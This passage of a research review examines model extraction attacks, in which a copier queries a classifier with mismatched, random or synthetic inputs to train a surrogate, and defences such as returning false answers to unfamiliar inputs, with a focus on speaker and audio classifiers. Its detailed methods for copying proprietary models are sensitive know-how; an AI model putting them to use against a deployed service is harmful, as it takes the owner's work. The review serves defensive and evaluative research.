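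The mismatch was also smaller than it looks, because the ResNet victims were pretrained on ImageNet, which also supplied the queries, and the transformers on a larger version of it. Hsu and colleagues' speech encoders had a similar link to LibriSpeech. The experiment has no surrogate trained on 5,000 of the victim's own pictures either, so the losses on indoor scenes and objects may come largely from the small number of queries. For Caltech-256, 4,500 training pictures average fewer than 18 per class.

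### Measuring how far the queries are from the private data

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports the distance between queries and private data alongside the copies' accuracy. Both the victim models and the copies use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing a pretrained network and training only small matrices added to some of its layers. The copier could send up to 10,000 queries.

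Some attacks, including Knockoff Nets, drew on CC3M, a set of three million captioned pictures from the web. Another of these attacks selected pictures whose captions resembled the names of the victim's classes. Wang and colleagues' own attack needs no real pictures. A language model writes descriptions of each class, and a public image generator turns them into images. This requires the class names. A speaker recogniser's classes are people, and it might not reveal their names. Even if it did, the names would be of little use to a speech generator that had not been trained on those people's voices.

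Their measure of distance is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A standard image network converts every picture in both sets to a vector of features. If the two sets of vectors have means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$, then

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The FID is zero when the means and covariances match. The table gives the FID for three sources, followed by the retained accuracy when victim and surrogate start from the same pretrained network. The synthetic results come from the simpler version of the attack, which queries the victim with generated images without selecting among them.

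| Victim's task | Classes | Web pictures (Knockoff Nets) | Web pictures chosen by caption | Synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 51.4; 0.81 | 41.6; 0.82 | 2.1; 0.86 |
| Objects | 256 | 8.9; 0.91 | 4.3; 0.87 | 5.6; 0.93 |
| Indoor scenes | 67 | 22.0; 0.93 | 6.7; 0.95 | 6.9; 0.96 |
| Food | 101 | 50.0; 0.91 | 25.5; 0.87 | 19.5; 0.87 |
| Flowers | 102 | 55.8; 0.77 | 34.8; 0.82 | 16.6; 0.95 |

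Overall, the quality of the surrogate is only weakly related to how closely the proxy images match the private ones. Wang and colleagues credit their success to synthetic images that match closely, and the large gain on flowers fits that explanation. But choosing web images by caption always brought them closer to the private data and improved the surrogate on only three of the five tasks. On food, the most distant images produced the best surrogate. With Knockoff Nets, birds and food had nearly the same FID, but the food surrogate retained ten percentage points more of its victim's accuracy.

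Changing the surrogate's pretrained network lowered retained accuracy far more than changing the source of the queries, and it had the larger effect on every task. When the surrogate started from a network pretrained by a different method on a smaller version of ImageNet, retained accuracy with Knockoff Nets fell from 0.81 to 0.08 on birds and from 0.93 to 0.49 on indoor scenes. The drop was smaller with synthetic pictures, but retained accuracy on birds still fell from 0.86 to 0.52. The second network may be a worse starting point for these tasks, and the paper doesn't report that network's accuracy when it is trained on the victim's own data.

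Wang and colleagues did train such surrogates on the victims' own training data, but their aim was to see where a nearly perfect copy would still differ from its victim. On birds and indoor scenes, the surrogate and victim gave more similar predictions on the victim's test set than on web pictures. This reverses the usual set-up, since the training data is matched and the test data is mismatched. The result suggests that a copy is most reliable on data similar to its training data.

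Their comparison uses cross-entropy, though, which exaggerates the difference because even an identical copy scores above zero unless the victim is completely certain. A perfect copy scores 0.06 if the victim gives two classes 99% and 1%, and 0.69 if it gives them 50% each. A bird classifier is presumably less certain about random web pictures than about birds, so part of the gap would appear even if the copy were exact. Measuring fidelity on both kinds of picture would have avoided the problem.

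### Text classifiers and nonsense queries

Text classifiers can be copied even with queries that don't make sense. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied victims built on BERT, a public language model pretrained on a large amount of text. They queried the victims with either random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary or real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs. Their surrogates also started from BERT, and they sent as many queries as the victim had training examples.

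| Task | Victim | Surrogate, random words | Surrogate, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? (SST2) | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 76.1% | – | 66.8% |

The SQuAD scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one. On BoolQ, training on random words failed to converge, and even the Wikipedia result is poor, since always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%. Sending 50 times as many Wikipedia queries raised that result to 72.7%.

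The nonsense text had some structure. On MNLI, the second sentence was the first with three words replaced, because real pairs often share many words. On SQuAD, the question reused words from the passage and began with a word such as "what". The noise test in the speaker study isn't a close equivalent, because random words are still real words, and each appears many times in BERT's training data. Real speech cut into short pieces and shuffled would be closer.

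More queries closed most of the gap on SQuAD. With ten times as many, the model extracted with random words scored 85.8 and the one extracted with Wikipedia text scored 89.4, 1.2 points below the victim. On MNLI, neither source produced a model above 79.7% at any query volume, about six points below the victim. More queries can apparently compensate for a mismatched proxy dataset on some tasks but not others.

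The speaker study's surrogate was trained from scratch, so a comparison without BERT is more relevant to it. Krishna and colleagues trained a smaller network, QANet, to copy the SQuAD victim. They did not pretrain it as a language model, although it did use pretrained word vectors. QANet scored 79.5 when trained on the original questions and the victim's answers, so it was capable of the task, but only 58.9 with Wikipedia queries. The mismatch lowered its score by 20.6 points, compared with 4.5 for a surrogate that started from BERT. The speaker surrogate lost 20.9 points. The closeness of that figure to QANet's is a coincidence, since the tasks and scores are different, but the QANet and BERT results suggest that pretraining on other speech might have recovered much of the speaker surrogate's loss.

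Krishna and colleagues also measured agreement on new queries made in the same way as the surrogate's training data. The Wikipedia surrogate agreed with the victim at only 59.2 F1 on these queries, compared with 86.6 on real SQuAD questions. The victim's answers to nonsense queries seem to be partly arbitrary, since five victims trained identically except for the random seed agreed with one another at 90.4 on real questions but 53.0 on Wikipedia queries. Testing on the proxy dataset therefore understates fidelity for question answering, though it probably overstates it for speaker classifiers.

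In *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues later repeated the attack with a surrogate that started from a multilingual language model. The victim worked in only one language and the queries were again gibberish, but the surrogate did far better than the victim in several other languages. It must have learned those languages in pretraining and only the task from the victim's answers.

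### Is audio harder to copy?

Afonja and colleagues based their contrast between speaker and image features on a single image victim, SVHN, which is close to the worst choice for that purpose because it can be copied with almost any queries. Truong and colleagues lost 0.3 points on it with unrelated photographs and still reached 84.1% with noise. Results on SVHN are therefore weak evidence of how a mismatch affects image classifiers in general. The clothing victim, whose surrogate fell to 47.26% when the queries were handwritten digits, would have supported the opposite conclusion.

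SVHN also has 10 classes, compared with 1,251 speakers. Removing half the digits from the queries lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while removing 84% of the readers lowered speaker accuracy from 80.06% to 37.58%. The larger drop may be partly due to the larger share of classes removed. When Hinton and colleagues removed eight of ten handwritten digits, their student's accuracy was 52.7% before they corrected its biases, so a student trained on images can have a comparable drop in accuracy when a similar share of classes is missing.

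The number of classes alone doesn't explain the losses either. With mismatched queries, surrogates of image classifiers retained 0.52 of the victim's accuracy on ten kinds of clothing, 0.92 on 43 traffic signs and 0.81 on 200 kinds of bird. The speaker surrogate's 0.78 falls within that range. The method matters at least as much as the number of classes. Raj and Varma and Wang and colleagues both copied classifiers of 67 indoor scenes using general photographs as queries. Retained accuracy was 0.68 in Raj and Varma's experiment and 0.93 in Wang and colleagues', where the copier had twice as many queries and trained more than the last layer.

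Surrogates trained on a single audio recording lost more accuracy when classifying 100 speakers than when classifying three types of sound, which suggests that the larger loss came from the number or similarity of the classes rather than from the use of audio. No published experiment has separated the effects of input type, number of classes and task difficulty, so the evidence doesn't show that audio classifiers are harder to copy than image classifiers.

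VoxCeleb would make it possible to separate them, because its videos contain both the faces and the voices of the same 1,251 people. One victim model could be trained to recognise the faces and another the voices, and each could then be queried with the faces or voices of other people from the same kind of video. Only the identities would change, so the mismatch would be the same kind for both. Shortening the clips or blurring the faces could give the two victims the same accuracy, making the tasks about equally difficult. Repeating the test with 10, 100 and 1,251 people would show the effect of the number of classes, if the number of queries per person stayed constant.

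Each victim would also need a surrogate trained on the victim's own data, to separate the performance lost to mismatch from the performance ordinarily lost in copying. If mismatch reduced performance more for voices than for faces at every number of people, that would be evidence that audio is harder. If it reduced performance only a little for both with ten people but a lot with 1,251, the large number of people would be the main cause.

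A first step that takes much less work is to retrain the speaker victim on ten LibriSpeech readers and query it with VoxCeleb again. Querying the same victim with noise would then give a result to compare with the 84.1% for house numbers, since both victims would have ten classes.

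## Diverse queries and informative answers: which matters more than resemblance

Neither the type of input nor the number of classes explains why some proxy datasets work and others don't. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a proxy dataset works when the victim gives varied answers to it, and that resemblance to the private data matters less. If so, someone with mismatched recordings could still copy the model by finding ones that the victim assigns to many different speakers. The paper's evidence supports part of this claim, but in other experiments, surrogates trained on answers that were almost certainly varied performed poorly.

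### Two kinds of entropy

Entropy measures how evenly probability falls across the classes. Liu and colleagues average the victim's answers to all the queries and take the entropy of that average:

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar f_k\ln\bar f_k,\qquad \bar f_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_k(x_i),$$

where $f_k(x_i)$ is again the victim's probability for class $k$ on query $x_i$. $H$ is zero if every answer puts all its probability on the same class. It reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, if the average is equal for all classes.

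One could also take the entropy of each answer first and average afterwards:

$$h=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k(x_i)\ln f_k(x_i).$$

This measures how uncertain the victim model's prediction is for each query. Four sets of 100 queries to a four-speaker classifier show that the two can differ completely.

| Victim's answers to 100 queries | Entropy of the average answer, $H$ | Average entropy of each answer, $h$ | Coverage |
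|---|---|---|---|
| Certain every time, 25 clips per speaker | 1.39 | 0 | 100% |
| Certain every time, 97 clips for Ana and one for each of the others | 0.17 | 0 | 100% |
| 28% Ana and 24% each for the others, every time | 1.38 | 1.38 | 25% |
| Certain it is Ana, every time | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The first and third sets have almost the same $H$, but every clip in the third gets the same answer, so the answers contain no information about how the speakers differ. The gap between $H$ and $h$ measures how much knowing the query narrows down the answer. It is 1.39 in the first set and zero in the third.

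Liu and colleagues define diversity as the entropy of the victim's prediction probabilities, which could mean either $H$ or $h$, but their numbers show that they use $H$. The CIFAR-10 victim's own dataset has a diversity of 2.30, which is $\ln 10$, the maximum for ten classes. A victim with 93% accuracy presumably makes confident predictions on most of its own pictures, so $h$ would be far lower.

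Unlike coverage, entropy also reflects how often each class appears. If one computes $H$ from the top classes alone, $e^H$ can be read as an effective number of classes, which can't exceed the number covered. In the largest synthetic batch in the study by Afonja and colleagues, coverage was 78%, or about 975 speakers, but the answers were so skewed that the effective number was at most about 220.

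Entropy doesn't measure whether the victim's answers are useful for training the surrogate. If the victim named speakers at random, its answers would have close to the maximum entropy, but the surrogate would learn nothing from them.

### Six sources of queries

Liu and colleagues copied one CIFAR-10 victim, which had 93.0% accuracy, using queries from six sources. The effective number of classes below is $e^H$.

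| Queries | Entropy | Effective number of classes | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 1.05 | 2.9 | 18.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.10 | 3.0 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 3.3 | 32.8% |
| Their own synthetic pictures | 1.95 | 7.0 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 8.7 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 10.0 | 92.5% |

The paper describes the correlation between entropy and surrogate quality as clear, and faces did worse than noise, which shows that realistic pictures aren't enough. But the six sources in the table fall into two groups, three poor and three good, and within the poor group noise has the highest entropy without giving the best surrogate. Two of the good sources, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, also resemble the private data most, so only the synthetic pictures help distinguish the effect of diversity from that of resemblance.

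Accuracy varies a lot between studies, probably for reasons that entropy doesn't capture. Against a CIFAR-10 victim of similar accuracy, Truong and colleagues' surrogate did far better with house numbers (66.6%), but with noise it did no better than guessing. The two victims' answers are unlikely to differ enough to explain this, and training choices probably matter more. Liu and colleagues raised their surrogate's accuracy from 75.8% to 88.5% by changing only the loss function used to train it on synthetic pictures.

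### Pictures that look nothing like the private data

The synthetic pictures come from a generator network that trains alongside the surrogate. It is trained only to produce batches of pictures on which the surrogate's average output has high entropy. It uses the surrogate's outputs because an attacker can't get the victim's gradients. The pictures look little like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles to a person, yet the surrogate reached 92.1% fidelity with them, almost as high as with CIFAR-100.

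That result took 20 million queries, 400 times the number of training photographs in CIFAR-100, so the two sources differ greatly in how much each query helps.

The pictures may also resemble the private data in the victim's internal features, even if a person sees no likeness. Liu and colleagues plotted these features for 512 pictures from each method. Their own pictures lay closer to the private data than noise did, and they report that methods whose pictures matched the private data better generally gave better surrogates. This weakens the case against resemblance, which rules out visual likeness as a requirement but not likeness in the victim's features.

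Two results suggest that high entropy isn't the only reason these queries work. An earlier method, which generates pictures on which victim and surrogate disagree, reached 86.9% with pictures of comparatively low entropy. Liu and colleagues accept this as evidence that difficult queries can also produce a good surrogate. When they removed the generator's convolutional layers, which give its pictures smooth local patterns, the surrogate did no better than with noise. They attribute this to lower diversity, but the loss of those patterns could also explain it.

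Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the generator for high $h$, or for an even spread of top classes, and both versions worked nearly as well. The result for even spread is puzzling because a tiny change to a picture almost never changes its top class, so the loss as written gives the generator nothing to learn from. They describe no workaround. If they used none, smooth patterns from a generator that never learned to be diverse were good enough, which would fit Asano and Saeed's finding that a surrogate needs structure more than variability.

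### When varied answers are not enough

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues tested how the copier's data and other choices affect the result. They trained three victims on CIFAR-10: a small network called SimpleNet, a larger ResNet-34, and a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. They attacked each victim in 180 ways, combining three surrogate networks, three sources of queries, five query volumes from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing the queries. The victims returned only hard labels.

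The three sources were CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10 (which has the same ten classes but more varied pictures), and synthetic photographs that a public image generator made from short descriptions such as "cat photo". The table shows fidelity for a pretrained ResNet-18 surrogate with 45,000 queries. The copier's check uses held-out pictures from the copier's own source, and the real test uses CIFAR-10's test set.

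| Victim (accuracy) | CIFAR-10, real test | CINIC-10, copier's check | CINIC-10, real test | Synthetic, copier's check | Synthetic, real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet (91.76%) | 91.71% | 76.02% | 87.83% | 90.80% | 78.78% |
| ResNet-34 (93.61%) | 93.40% | 77.88% | 89.64% | 92.94% | 77.28% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained (97.14%) | 95.44% | 83.48% | 91.76% | 97.50% | 74.00% |

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that problem-domain data works better when it is more complex than the original data than when it is simpler. Replacing the original images with CINIC-10 lowered fidelity by about four percentage points, while replacing them with the synthetic images lowered it by 13 to 21 points.

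Label diversity can't explain that difference. The victims assigned between 88% and 97% of the held-out synthetic pictures to the intended class, so if the ten classes had similar numbers of pictures, the answers were spread almost evenly, yet the surrogates were still poor. The pictures lacked variety within each class. Asking for a "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour, so the researchers listed about thirty kinds of bird instead. Their instructions also excluded close-ups, partial views, blurred backgrounds and groups of animals, all of which are common in real photographs.

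This also explains why copiers with simple data overestimate their success. They check the surrogate on held-out pictures from the same narrow source as the queries, so it can agree with the victim on them using a few obvious features. The surrogate never had to learn how the victim classifies animals that are half hidden or seen from an awkward angle, and the check contains few such pictures. With only 1,000 synthetic queries, accuracy was already above 93% on the copier's check, against about 66% on the real test. The check also ranked the attacks in the wrong order. Fidelity to the pretrained victim was the highest of all on the check, at 97.50%, but the lowest on the real test, at 74.00%.

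The finding about complexity rests on only two alternatives to the original data. Oliynyk and colleagues judge complexity by comparing the surrogates' results on the copier's check with their results on the real test, so the measure depends on how the surrogates perform. CINIC-10 may have an unfair advantage. About a fifth of the published dataset is CIFAR-10 pictures, and the rest is small ImageNet pictures. The paper describes no step to remove the CIFAR-10 pictures, so some of the queries may have been original data. The paper's conclusion also covers only problem-domain data.

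The speaker study shows no sign of an advantage for complex data. VoxCeleb is more varied than LibriSpeech, but the surrogate retained about the same share of the victim's accuracy with queries from either corpus. However, the two victims differed too much for a fair test.

Pretraining reduced the damage from simple data. Against the SimpleNet victim, switching from original to synthetic queries lowered the fidelity of the pretrained ResNet-18 surrogate by 13 points and that of a SimpleNet surrogate trained from scratch by 22. The two surrogates also differ in size, but the result agrees with the earlier comparison of text surrogates with and without BERT.

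Choosing queries carefully also helped in some cases. Oliynyk and colleagues used active learning, which trains the surrogate in rounds and selects new pictures that lie near its current decision boundaries and differ from one another. Against both ResNet victims, 10,000 synthetic pictures chosen this way produced a more accurate surrogate than all 45,000 did. This was not true against SimpleNet, and the benefit was unreliable with 1,000 or 5,000 queries.

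The surrogates also copied correct answers much better than mistakes. With the original data and the same architecture as the non-pretrained ResNet-34 victim, the surrogate matched 98.4% of the victim's correct answers and 21.1% of its wrong ones. Another network can learn the patterns behind correct answers from the images, but many mistakes depend on chance details of the victim's training. This difference may explain why a more accurate victim gave higher fidelity when the surrogate had good data.

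### Making the answers false

Changing what the victim returns while keeping the queries the same tests more directly whether informative answers matter. Oliynyk and colleagues tried two defences that alter only about 1% of the labels, and in most cases the surrogate's performance fell by no more than 1%. Shafran and colleagues went much further, with a victim that returns true answers for familiar inputs and plausible false ones for everything else.

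Their victim treats an input as familiar if its confidence in the top class exceeds a threshold. For any other input, it finds the most similar cluster of training pictures and returns probabilities typical of a different class, which the researchers had randomly assigned to that cluster. Similar queries tend to get the same false class, so the answers look like those of a real classifier and a surrogate can learn from them.

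In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the copier had part of the original training set and added queries from other sources. Without those queries, a copier with 10% of the training set reached 79.2% accuracy, and one with half of it reached 92.1%. Shafran and colleagues' plots show that, against the altered victim, accuracy fell close to what the copier would have achieved without the added queries, or below it. The drop was largest for copiers with the least original data. The surrogates matched the false answers more often than chance, so they had used some of their capacity to learn a rule that was useless on the private data.

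This confirms that mismatched queries work only if the answers carry information about how the victim handles private data. Resemblance still matters against this victim because it determines which queries get true answers.

The effect was weaker for a text classifier queried with Wikipedia sentences or random real words. Those queries share many common words with the private data, so the victim model classified them with high confidence and returned its real predictions. Results for random strings of letters were closer to those for mismatched pictures.

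### What honest users pay

Honest users also get false answers when they send inputs on which the victim has low confidence. The table shows the CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The last column uses a temperature of 2, which lowers the victim's confidence in general. Shafran and colleagues used this setting against copiers.

| Confidence needed for a true answer | Accuracy, temperature 1 | Accuracy, temperature 2 |
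|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 75% | 94.5% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 93.2% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 92.0% | 60.4% |
| 99% | 88.9% | 2.3% |

At temperature 1 and a threshold of 90%, honest users lose only 2.3 points, but 59% of pure noise images pass as familiar because the victim is so overconfident. At temperature 2, the same threshold stops almost all noise, but honest users lose 11.4 points. Shafran and colleagues present their altered victim as a benchmark for extraction methods and say it should not be considered a defence.

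Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, had already proposed the same idea as a defence, with much lower reported costs. They train a second network to give wrong answers and blend its output $\hat f$ with the victim's output $f$:

$$f'(x)=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha\hat f(x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{1000(c-\tau)}},$$

where $c$ is the victim's confidence in its top class and $\tau$ is the threshold. The factor of 1,000 makes this almost a switch. With a threshold of 0.90, a confidence of 0.91 gives an answer that is over 99.99% genuine, and a confidence of 0.89 gives one that is over 99.99% false.

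Kariyappa and Qureshi also train the victim to give low-confidence predictions on a separate set of unrelated pictures. This widens the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and may be one reason their defence harms honest users less than Shafran and colleagues' benchmark does. They report that the defence lowers surrogate accuracy by up to 40% while lowering the victim's own accuracy by less than 0.5%.

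Their most striking example involves a larger loss of accuracy for honest users. When the attacker used ImageNet pictures to query a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, the surrogate reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under a rival defence that slightly distorts every answer. At the settings compared, both defences lowered the victim's own accuracy by about seven points, from 98.2% to about 91%.

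Kariyappa and Qureshi doubt that a copier would gain much by treating only the confident answers as genuine, because few mismatched queries get genuine answers and the owner can make the false ones look equally confident.

### Telling a copier from a customer

The small effect on honest users depends on what they send. Kariyappa and Qureshi represent these users with a held-out test set from the same source as the training data, so by design nearly all of their inputs resemble the training data.

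Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, consider this assumption increasingly unreliable because large models now learn from broad public data and copiers may have similarly broad collections, so separating copiers' queries from honest ones may be infeasible. The *MISLEADER* defence treats all queries alike and replaces the victim with several models trained to be accurate but hard to imitate. *ADS-C* (2026) adds that detection based on unfamiliar inputs fails against copiers with in-distribution data. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), which protects classifiers of graph data, still starts from the assumption.

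Shafran and colleagues argue that detection is hard in principle. They cite a proof that reliably detecting inputs altered to deceive a classifier is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, and use it to show that a copier would struggle to work out which queries got true answers. The victim's owner faces a version of the same problem. However, the proof concerns deliberate alterations, and an owner may find it easy to tell an audiobook from a YouTube interview. The more practical difficulty is that the owner can't conclude that someone is a copier just because they send an unfamiliar recording.

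### No test on audio

No published study seems to have tested whether giving false answers to unfamiliar inputs protects an audio classifier from extraction. The closest work concerns watermarks, which are hidden behaviours that let an owner recognise a copy. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEA-Defender*, designed one that survives extraction and tested it on speech as well as images and text. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) describes watermarks for speech recognisers that use added noise or unrelated sounds. A watermark can help prove that a model is a copy, but it doesn't make the copy less accurate.

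*On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Bukhsh and Saeed, 2022) does, however, test the detection step on sound. It applies the confidence rule to a classifier of 31 English keywords, sets the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary test clips, and counts how many clips from other collections the rule also accepts. It compares this rule with one that uses the classifier's internal features to measure how far a clip lies from its nearest neighbours among the training clips.

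| Unfamiliar clips | Accepted by confidence | Accepted by nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| English commands (Speech Commands) | 73.0% | 52.3% |
| Spanish keywords | 67.3% | 39.4% |
| Coughs, sneezes and similar sounds | 36.2% | 4.7% |
| Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | 34.0% | 9.8% |
| Average of seven collections | 45.1% | 17.0% |

With this confidence rule, a copier using Speech Commands would get true answers to 73% of the queries, while honest users would get false answers to 5% of ordinary clips. Detection was worst for the clips most like the training data, which are probably also among the most useful to a copier. Some of the accepted commands may have been words on the classifier's list. More recent methods still accept many unfamiliar clips. In a test on machine sounds, *AP-OOD* (2026) accepted 22.35% of them, compared with 36.43% for the confidence rule.

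None of these classifiers had the extra training on unrelated examples that Kariyappa and Qureshi used, so a purpose-built defence might do better. But the tests also leave out honest customers with poor recordings. A listed speaker's call from a noisy street on a new phone may resemble the victim model's training data less than a stranger's recording from a quiet studio. A false answer would then identify the customer as somebody else. Declining to answer would be safer, but a copier would then know which queries to discard.

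The LibriSpeech clips re-recorded in noisy rooms, from the earlier test of waveform networks, could stand in for such customers' queries. The owner could send a speaker classifier those clips along with VoxCeleb queries and measure how many of each get false answers at every threshold. If the defence gave false answers to listed readers in noisy rooms about as often as to celebrities, it would mostly harm customers.
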